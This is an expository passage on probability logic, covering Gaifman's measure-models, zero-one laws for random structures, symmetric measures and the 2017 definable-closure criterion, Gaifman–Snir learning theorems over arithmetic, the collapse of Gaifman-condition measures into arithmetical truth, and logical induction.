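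Suppose that neither σ nor ¬σ followed from the axioms, for some sentence σ without names. Then σ would be true in one countable structure that satisfies the axioms and false in another. This is impossible, because those two structures are isomorphic and so the same sentences without names are true in both. Therefore σ or ¬σ follows from the axioms. Its proof uses only finitely many axioms, each with probability 1, so it also has probability 1. Every sentence without names therefore has probability 0 or 1, while a sentence with names, such as R(a,b), can have a probability in between.

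For undirected graphs, a coin toss for each pair of points decides whether an edge joins them. Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2012) explain in *Invariant measures concentrated on countable structures* that the result is, with probability 1, a copy of one particular graph, the Rado graph. This holds for any coin bias strictly between 0 and 1. A sentence without names therefore has the same probability whether each edge has probability 0.1 or 0.9.

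### Fagin's law for finite structures

Gaifman considered only infinite domains here. In the law that Fagin proved for finite structures, the limit for each sentence, 0 or 1, is the sentence's probability in the Rabin–Scott example. To see why, choose a structure with n individuals uniformly at random. An extension axiom about m individuals can fail for at most nᵐ lists. For each list, the other n − m individuals all fail to fit with probability (1 − 1/2²ᵐ⁺¹)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. So the axiom is false with probability at most

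nᵐ(1 − 1/2²ᵐ⁺¹)ⁿ⁻ᵐ.

For m = 1, this is about 0.07 when n = 50 and 0.0002 when n = 100, and for every m it tends to 0. For any sentence without names, either it or its negation follows from finitely many extension axioms, so the fraction of structures in which the sentence is true tends to 1 or 0. Fagin points out the surprising consequence that any finite number of extension axioms are true together in some structure of every large enough finite size, although no finite structure satisfies all of them, because they always require a further individual.

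The law depends on the restriction to relations. With a name c, the sentence F(c) is true in half of all structures of any size. With a function symbol f, the sentence ∀x(f(x) ≠ x) is true in a fraction (1 − 1/n)ⁿ of the structures with n individuals, which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37. The law also fails if we allow quantification over relations, because a sentence can then state that the individuals can be divided into pairs, which is true when n is even and false when n is odd.

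Conditional probabilities can alternate even for first-order sentences. Let σ state that every individual is linked in both directions to exactly one other, and let τ state that σ holds either for the whole domain or for the domain with one individual removed. The conditional probability of σ given τ is 1 when n is even and 0 when n is odd. The probabilities of σ and τ both tend to 0, and the conditional probability is undefined in the infinite measure-model.

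### Symmetric measures

The Rabin–Scott measure is symmetric in Carnap's sense, meaning that renaming individuals changes no probabilities. The coin tosses also make statements about separate groups of individuals independent. Kruckman (2014), in *Sampling Measures and Limits of Finite Structures*, states that any symmetric measure with this independence property, on structures with a countably infinite domain, gives every sentence without names probability 0 or 1.

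Every other symmetric measure of this kind is an average of such independent ones, possibly infinitely many. Putting half the weight on "everything is F" and half on fair coin tosses gave ∀xF(x) probability 0.5, because this law has probability 1 in the first component and 0 in the second. The table for the two lamps also comes from an average, with equal weight on two coins that come up "faulty" with probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11. Finding lamp a faulty makes the first coin more likely, which raises the probability that lamp b is faulty to 0.8. So under a symmetric measure, learning about a general law amounts to learning which component is the right one. The Rabin–Scott measure has only one component, so no evidence of positive probability can change the probability it gives to a sentence without names.

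Gaifman asked which theories have a symmetric measure-model that gives all their sentences probability 1. Ackerman, Freer and Patel (2017), in *Countable infinitary theories admitting an invariant measure*, report that Gaifman found one for every countable first-order theory, but that some theories have only symmetric measure-models without strict equality. Strict equality means that different members of U count as different individuals, so a = b has probability 0 unless a and b are the same name.

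A symmetric measure-model is easy to construct without strict equality. The construction starts with an ordinary countable structure in which the theory is true and gives its individuals the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on (or any positive weights that add up to 1, if there are finitely many). It then assigns each of infinitely many names an individual, chosen independently at random with these weights. All names have the same status, and with probability 1 every individual gets a name. But the symmetry is rather trivial, because many names refer to the same individual.

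With strict equality, some simple theories have no symmetric measure-model over an infinite domain. One example is the theory that exactly one thing is F. By symmetry, every F(aᵢ) has the same probability, which must be 0, as in the fair lottery. The Gaifman condition then gives ∃xF(x) probability 0, but the theory requires it to be 1. The problem doesn't arise in a finite domain, where ten individuals could each be F with probability 1/10. Gaifman wrote that characterising the theories that do have such a measure-model "seems to be difficult", and left the question open.

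### The answer of 2017

Ackerman and colleagues answered the question for countable languages and countable domains. They showed that a set of first-order sentences has a symmetric measure-model with strict equality if and only if it is part of some complete, consistent theory with trivial definable closure. A complete theory has trivial definable closure if, in every structure that satisfies it, nothing is definable from a list of individuals except the members of the list. An individual b is definable from a₁, ..., aₙ if some formula φ(a₁, ..., aₙ, y) is true of b and of nothing else.

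The theory of dense orders without endpoints meets the condition. In this theory, < puts all individuals in a line, with another individual between any two and no first or last one. For any finite list of individuals, each gap between them contains infinitely many others, and no formula about the list distinguishes one of these from the others in its gap. The symmetric measure is constructed by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each name, independently and uniformly, and letting a < b mean that a's number is smaller. With probability 1, all the numbers are different and the order is dense without endpoints. Each of the six possible orders of three names has probability 1/6.

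The theory that everything is wired to exactly one other thing fails, because each individual's partner is definable from it. By symmetry, every other individual would have to be equally likely to be the partner of a given individual, which would again require a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets. Ackerman and colleagues apply this argument to every complete theory with non-trivial definable closure. If only some lists of individuals define a further one, they first condition on the event that a particular list does. This event has positive probability by symmetry.

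An incomplete theory has a symmetric measure-model if at least one of its completions passes the test. The theory of linear orders, for example, has one because adding density and the absence of endpoints gives a completion that passes, even though adding that every element has an immediate successor leads to failure.

The proof in the other direction generalises the method of drawing random numbers. In a theory with trivial definable closure, if an individual outside a given list satisfies a formula about the list, at least one other individual, a double, satisfies it too. Ackerman and colleagues start with a finite piece of a structure and put weights on its individuals. They repeatedly replace each individual with two doubles that share its weight equally, and add new individuals of small weight where the theory requires something to exist. In the limit this gives a structure as large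 as the set of real numbers, in which no individual has positive weight. They then assign each name an individual at random, and different names get different individuals with probability 1.

This method also works where independent coin tosses don't. Suppose we want a random triangle-free graph that contains every finite triangle-free graph and looks the same from any two copies of one. Tossing a coin independently for each edge produces a triangle with probability 1, unless there are no edges at all. Choosing uniformly among the triangle-free graphs on n points doesn't work either, because for large n, the points of nearly all of them fall into two groups with no edges inside either group. Ackerman and colleagues credit Petrov and Vershik with the first symmetric construction, in 2010. It samples points from a triangle-free graph with as many points as there are real numbers.

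The 2012 paper had already determined which single countable structures a symmetric measure can produce with probability 1, up to isomorphism. Its criterion is that, for any finite list of individuals in the structure, the symmetries that leave each of them in place do not all leave some other individual in place. The 2017 criterion is about formulas, and it can hold when the 2012 criterion fails. Let the language have infinitely many one-place predicates F₁, F₂, ..., and toss a fair coin for every atomic statement. With probability 1, any two individuals differ on some predicate, so the resulting structure has no symmetries except the one that leaves everything in place. Yet a first-order formula mentions only finitely many predicates and can't single out an individual, so the first-order theory has trivial definable closure.

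In an infinitary language, Gödel's completeness theorem has no counterpart for the same example. Each individual has an infinite sequence of answers to "is it F₁?", "is it F₂?" and so on. For any particular sequence, each individual has it with probability 0, and there are only countably many individuals, so the infinitary sentence "nothing has exactly this sequence" has probability 1. There is one such sentence for every sequence, and no structure can satisfy them all, because every individual has some sequence. So the infinitary sentences of probability 1 have a measure-model but no ordinary model. Kruckman shows that this happens for every symmetric measure with independence between separate groups of individuals, unless the measure produces copies of a single countable structure with probability 1.

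## Arithmetic, computability and logical uncertainty, 1982 to 2026

Under the Gaifman condition, evidence about named individuals can make a universal law nearly certain. Suppose we give "everything is F" a prior probability of 0.5 and put the other 0.5 on a coin of unknown bias, with all biases from 0 to 1 equally likely. Such a coin gives n positive cases in a row with probability 1/(n + 1). After n positive cases, the conditional probability of the law is therefore

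0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is 10/11 after nine cases, and it tends to 1.

Moving a probability of 0.1 from the law to the hypothesis "every named thing is F, but some unnamed thing is not" violates the condition. Positive cases fit this hypothesis and the law equally well, so they cannot favour either. The conditional probability of the law is about 0.73 after nine cases and never rises above 0.8.

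A law implies its instances, so its conditional probability given the first n of them is μ(∀xφ(x)) divided by μ(φ(a₁) ∧ ... ∧ φ(aₙ)). Hutter and colleagues point out that this ratio tends to 1 exactly when the law has positive probability and the probabilities of the conjunctions converge to that probability. The Gaifman condition guarantees the convergence, but the law's positive probability has to be required separately. Requiring it for every satisfiable sentence conflicts with the Gaifman condition in some languages, as the example of an extra individual outside the sequence 0, S(0), S(S(0)), ... showed. Hutter and colleagues therefore require it only for sentences true in some separating interpretation. They prove that a measure can confirm every universal law true in some separating interpretation if and only if it meets both this weaker requirement and the Gaifman condition. Such measures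 exist for every countable language, because the earlier construction of an open-minded measure also works with separating interpretations.

Gaifman and Snir had proved a more general result about learning that also covers sentences with many quantifiers. If we learn the truth values of all the atomic statements, one after another, then with probability 1 the conditional probability of every sentence tends to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. This applies even to "everything is wired to something", which no finite amount of evidence about individual wires can prove or refute. They also proved that if two people give probability 0 to the same events, then with probability 1 their conditional probabilities eventually become arbitrarily close, for all sentences at once.

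Gaifman and Snir call these "inner answers" to the question whether evidence reveals the truth. The phrase "with probability 1" refers to the learner's own prior, so the theorem shows that learners should expect to find the truth, but doesn't guarantee that they will find it whatever the world is like. Even this can fail without the Gaifman condition. For example, the measure that gave the nameless faulty lamp a weight of 0.3 keeps the probability of ∃xF(x) at 0.3, however many named lamps turn out to work.

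### Arithmetic with empirical predicates

Gaifman and Snir's language has a name for each natural number, symbols for addition and multiplication, and finitely many empirical symbols. One empirical symbol could be a predicate P, where P(13) might mean that toss 13 lands heads. All possible worlds have the natural numbers as their domain and the same arithmetic, so they differ only in how the empirical symbols are interpreted. The language can express hypotheses such as "every prime-numbered toss lands heads" and "the proportion of heads tends to one half".

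A true sentence of pure arithmetic holds in every world, so it has probability 1, and a false one has probability 0. The probabilities are therefore as complex as arithmetical truth. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines the set of true arithmetical sentences (with sentences coded as numbers). If a formula defined all the probabilities, even approximately, we could use it to define that set, so no such formula exists.

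Gaifman and Snir measure the complexity of a probability by its values on quantifier-free sentences about the empirical symbols, because those values determine all the others. They count a probability as computable if a program can approximate these values as closely as we like. An example is the probability that describes independent tosses of a coin whose bias is a computable number.

Mercier and colleagues object that this seems to remove the need for arithmetic, because definable priors then represent opinions only about non-arithmetical sentences. The objection is too harsh, since the measure still gives a probability to "every prime-numbered toss lands heads". The probabilities do become harder to calculate as sentences gain quantifiers, and Gaifman and Snir show by how much. If a program can compute the values for quantifier-free sentences, a program can compute in the limit the values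 for sentences with one block of quantifiers. That is, it produces guesses that converge to the right value, though it may never indicate how close they are. Each further block adds at most one more such limit.

### Open-mindedness against complexity

A probability is dogmatic about a sentence if it gives the sentence probability 0 even though the sentence is true in at least one of the possible worlds. Gaifman and Snir prove that every computable probability is dogmatic about some law that a simple program could express. They develop an idea of the philosopher Hilary Putnam, building a sequence of tosses by always choosing the outcome that is less likely under that probability, given the tosses so far.

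Take the prior from the start of this section, with F now meaning "heads", and choose heads whenever the two outcomes are equally likely:

| Toss | Probability of heads given earlier tosses | Outcome chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | tails |
| 2 | 1/3 | heads |
| 3 | 1/2 | heads |
| 4 | 3/5 | tails |
| 5 | 1/2 | heads |
| 6 | 4/7 | tails |

From the third toss on, heads and tails alternate, so the law is easy to state. Yet the prior gives each outcome in the sequence a conditional probability of at most 1/2, so the first n outcomes together have a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. By the Gaifman condition, the law then has probability 0. Even after a thousand tosses that follow the pattern, someone with this prior won't expect the next toss to follow it. For an arbitrary computable prior, a program may not be able to tell whether a probability is exactly 1/2, so Gaifman and Snir use a bound slightly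 above 1/2, and the argument still works.

To repair this failure, Gaifman and Snir construct another computable probability that gives the missed law probability 1, and average it with the old one. The result is a strictly less dogmatic prior, but it is also computable, so it gives some other law probability 0. Covering all the laws that computable priors cover requires a more complex prior. Gaifman and Snir show that a program can list all the computable probabilities in the limit. Weighting them by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on gives a prior that is computable in the limit and assigns positive probability to every sentence that any computable prior does. The same construction works at every higher level of complexity.

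No arithmetically definable prior gives positive probability to every consistent sentence, even if only its values on quantifier-free sentences have to be definable. Let τ be the sentence "P holds of exactly the numbers that code true sentences of arithmetic". We can express τ by stating how the truth of a complex sentence depends on the truth of simpler ones. It is consistent because P can be any set of numbers. If a definable prior gave τ positive probability, a sentence of arithmetic with code n would be true exactly when τ ∧ P(n) had positive probability. This would define arithmetical truth, contradicting Tarski's theorem.

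In Gaifman and Snir's language, every consistent sentence is true in some world where everything has a name. A prior on that language that meets Hutter and colleagues' weaker demand must therefore give τ positive probability, so it can't be definable.

### The collapse into arithmetical truth

Gaifman and Snir assume that arithmetical truths have probability 1. Mercier and colleagues derive this from the Gaifman condition and the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers, which leave some true sentences unproved. Suppose a coherent measure on the sentences of arithmetic gives these axioms probability 1 and meets the Gaifman condition, with 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on as the only names. Then it gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary natural numbers and 0 to every other sentence.

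The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers. We start with sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, such as "some number between 1 and 91 divides 91". A finite calculation shows whether such a sentence is true, and Peano arithmetic can reproduce the calculation. The axioms therefore prove the sentence if it is true and its negation if it is false, so μ gives it probability 1 or 0 accordingly.

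Suppose μ gives the right value to every sentence with at most k unbounded quantifiers, all at the front, and let ∃xψ(x) be such a sentence with k + 1 of them. If ∃xψ(x) is true, then ψ(n) is true for some number n and has probability 1. Then ∃xψ(x) also has probability 1, because ψ(n) implies it. If ∃xψ(x) is false, every instance ψ(n) is false and has probability 0. Every finite disjunction of instances then has probability 0, and by the Gaifman condition so does ∃xψ(x). For a sentence that begins with "for all", we apply the same argument to its negation.

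Mercier and colleagues begin their induction with sentences that have one block of "there exists" quantifiers in front of a bounded condition, and rely on the fact that Peano arithmetic proves all the true ones. This doesn't cover the false ones, which are the only ones that require the Gaifman condition. Starting the induction one step earlier, with bounded sentences, covers them.

The sentence "no number codes a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms" is true, but Gödel showed that the axioms can't prove it, so coherence allows it any probability from 0 to 1. For each number n, however, the axioms prove that n codes no such proof, so the Gaifman condition forces the general sentence to have probability 1.

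The axioms can't settle the matter because they also hold in nonstandard structures, which contain extra numbers beyond 0, S(0), S(S(0)) and so on. In some of these structures, an extra number counts as the code of a proof of a contradiction. By Gaifman's completeness theorem, a measure that gives the consistency sentence probability 0.5 still has a measure-model, but that model's domain includes extra numbers with their own names. So the collapse results from requiring the ordinary numerals to name everything, and the Gaifman condition alone doesn't cause it if we can enlarge the domain.

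By Tarski's theorem, the collapsed measure is not arithmetically definable. Extensions of it to a language with empirical predicates are not arithmetically definable either, because they agree with the collapsed measure on pure arithmetic.

### Computable in the limit, but not computable

Mercier and colleagues then drop the Gaifman condition and require only that the measure be coherent and give the theorems of Peano arithmetic probability 1. Some such measures are computable in the limit. To construct one, we go through all sentences in order and add each to the axioms unless the axioms and our earlier choices refute it, in which case we add its negation. We then give every sentence in the resulting theory probability 1 and every other sentence 0.

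A program can't generally establish that no refutation exists, but it can proceed as if none does, keep searching, and revise its choice if it finds one. Its choice for the first sentence changes at most once. After that choice has settled, the choice for the second sentence can change only finitely often, and the same holds for each later sentence once the choices before it have settled. Every choice therefore settles eventually, although the program may never be able to determine that it has.

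This measure takes only the values 0 and 1, so conditioning on evidence never changes it. To get a measure that evidence can change, Mercier and colleagues run the construction from several starting points, for example one with P(0) and one with ¬P(0), and take a weighted average of the results.

They also prove that no measure of this kind is computable. Suppose a program could approximate all the values of such a measure. We could then go through the sentences again and, for each sentence φ, calculate the probabilities of "our earlier choices and φ" and "our earlier choices and ¬φ" more and more precisely. These add up to the probability of our earlier choices, which is positive, so at least one of them is positive. As soon as the calculation shows that one is above 0, we choose φ or ¬φ accordingly. This would give us a computable, complete and consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic,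 which the incompleteness theorem rules out.

One-sided estimates are no easier to compute. A program that produced ever better lower bounds on the probability of every sentence would also produce ever better upper bounds, because a lower bound of 0.3 for ¬φ is an upper bound of 0.7 for φ.

Mercier and colleagues consider measures that are computable only in the limit useless to finite reasoners, because we never know how far the current guess is from the final value. Large-sample statistics also relies on limits, they point out, but it gives some guarantees about the rate of convergence. Their argument is a fair objection to using such a measure as a prior, but it doesn't rule out using a sequence of computable guesses that have useful properties before they converge.

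### Uncertainty about mathematics

Coherence already requires logical omniscience, or certainty about every theorem, including those nobody has proved. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Most of us are unsure of the digit because we haven't calculated it. This is logical uncertainty, and we can reduce it by thinking, without new observations.

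Mercier and colleagues suggest weakening coherence, for example by requiring only that someone who has learned A and "A implies B" be certain of B. They leave the details to future work. Another approach lets a reasoner's probabilities change over time and requires only that their limit be coherent. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Gaifman's 1964 paper with the first formal statement of the ideal of coherence.

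If a computer is to produce the changing probabilities, their limit can't meet the full Gaifman condition over the numerals, because the limit would then be arithmetical truth. A weaker requirement is to meet the condition only for the simplest laws, the Π₁ sentences. A Π₁ sentence puts "for all" in front of a condition that a program can check. An example is "this program never halts", which means that the program is still running at every step. A Π₂ sentence, such as "this program halts on every input", puts "for all" and then "there exists" in front of such a condition. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved in 2013 that if a computable reasoner's probability for every true Π₁ sentence tends to 1, then, given some plausible coherence properties, its limiting probabilities for some short true Π₂ sentences are arbitrarily low. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced the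 result in *New report* (2014).

Low limiting probabilities are unavoidable for some true sentences. If a program fails to halt on some input, the statement that it never halts on that input is a true Π₁ sentence. That statement therefore has a limiting probability of 1, and "this program halts on every input" has a limiting probability of 0. Now suppose that this second sentence has a limiting probability of at least 0.1 for every program that does halt on every input. We could then compute in the limit which programs halt on every input, by guessing "yes" whenever the current probability is above 0.05. But this is impossible, by a standard result in computability theory. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.1.

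This uses only the rules for negation and implication. A limit that meets all the coherence conditions and gives the Peano axioms probability 1 can't give every true Π₁ sentence probability 1. Otherwise, the method of choosing sentences with positive probability would produce a complete, consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and all true Π₁ sentences and is computable in the limit. A version of the incompleteness theorem one level up the arithmetical hierarchy rules this out. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Sawin and Demski's result as showing that Hutter and colleagues' proposal has no computable approximation.

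Garrabrant and colleagues keep the probabilities computable and achieve coherence in the limit. Their algorithm sets a daily price for a share in each sentence, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The price serves as the sentence's probability. A separate process slowly proves theorems. The logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no trading strategy generated by a polynomial-time program makes unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices of φ and ¬φ settled at a total of $0.90, for example, a trader could keep buying one share of each and make $0.10 on every pair. The prices must therefore add up to $1 in the limit.

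The criterion also gives the probabilities useful properties before they converge. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches $0.10 as n grows, long before the algorithm could calculate the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast its prices converge.

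They also prove that the algorithm is non-dogmatic, which here means that the limiting price of a sentence is $0 or $1 only if the axioms refute or prove it. The limiting prices therefore violate the Gaifman condition. For each number n, the price of "n does not code a proof of a contradiction from the Peano axioms" tends to $1, because this is a theorem. But the general sentence, which says that no number codes such a proof, is not a theorem, so its limiting price is below $1.

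Empirical laws have the same problem. The Peano axioms don't refute the hypothesis "F holds of exactly those numbers that do not code a contradiction from the Peano axioms, and some number does code one", so its limiting price is positive. Together with the axioms, this hypothesis implies F(0), F(1), F(2) and every other named instance, yet it contradicts the law "everything is F". Therefore, no number of positive instances can raise the law's conditional probability to 1 under the limiting prices, just as the probability of the law with an unnamed exception could never rise above 0.8.

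How much this matters depends on the prior probability of such hypotheses. If the law starts at 0.499 and the hypotheses with unnamed exceptions together start at 0.001, positive instances can still raise the law's probability towards 0.998.
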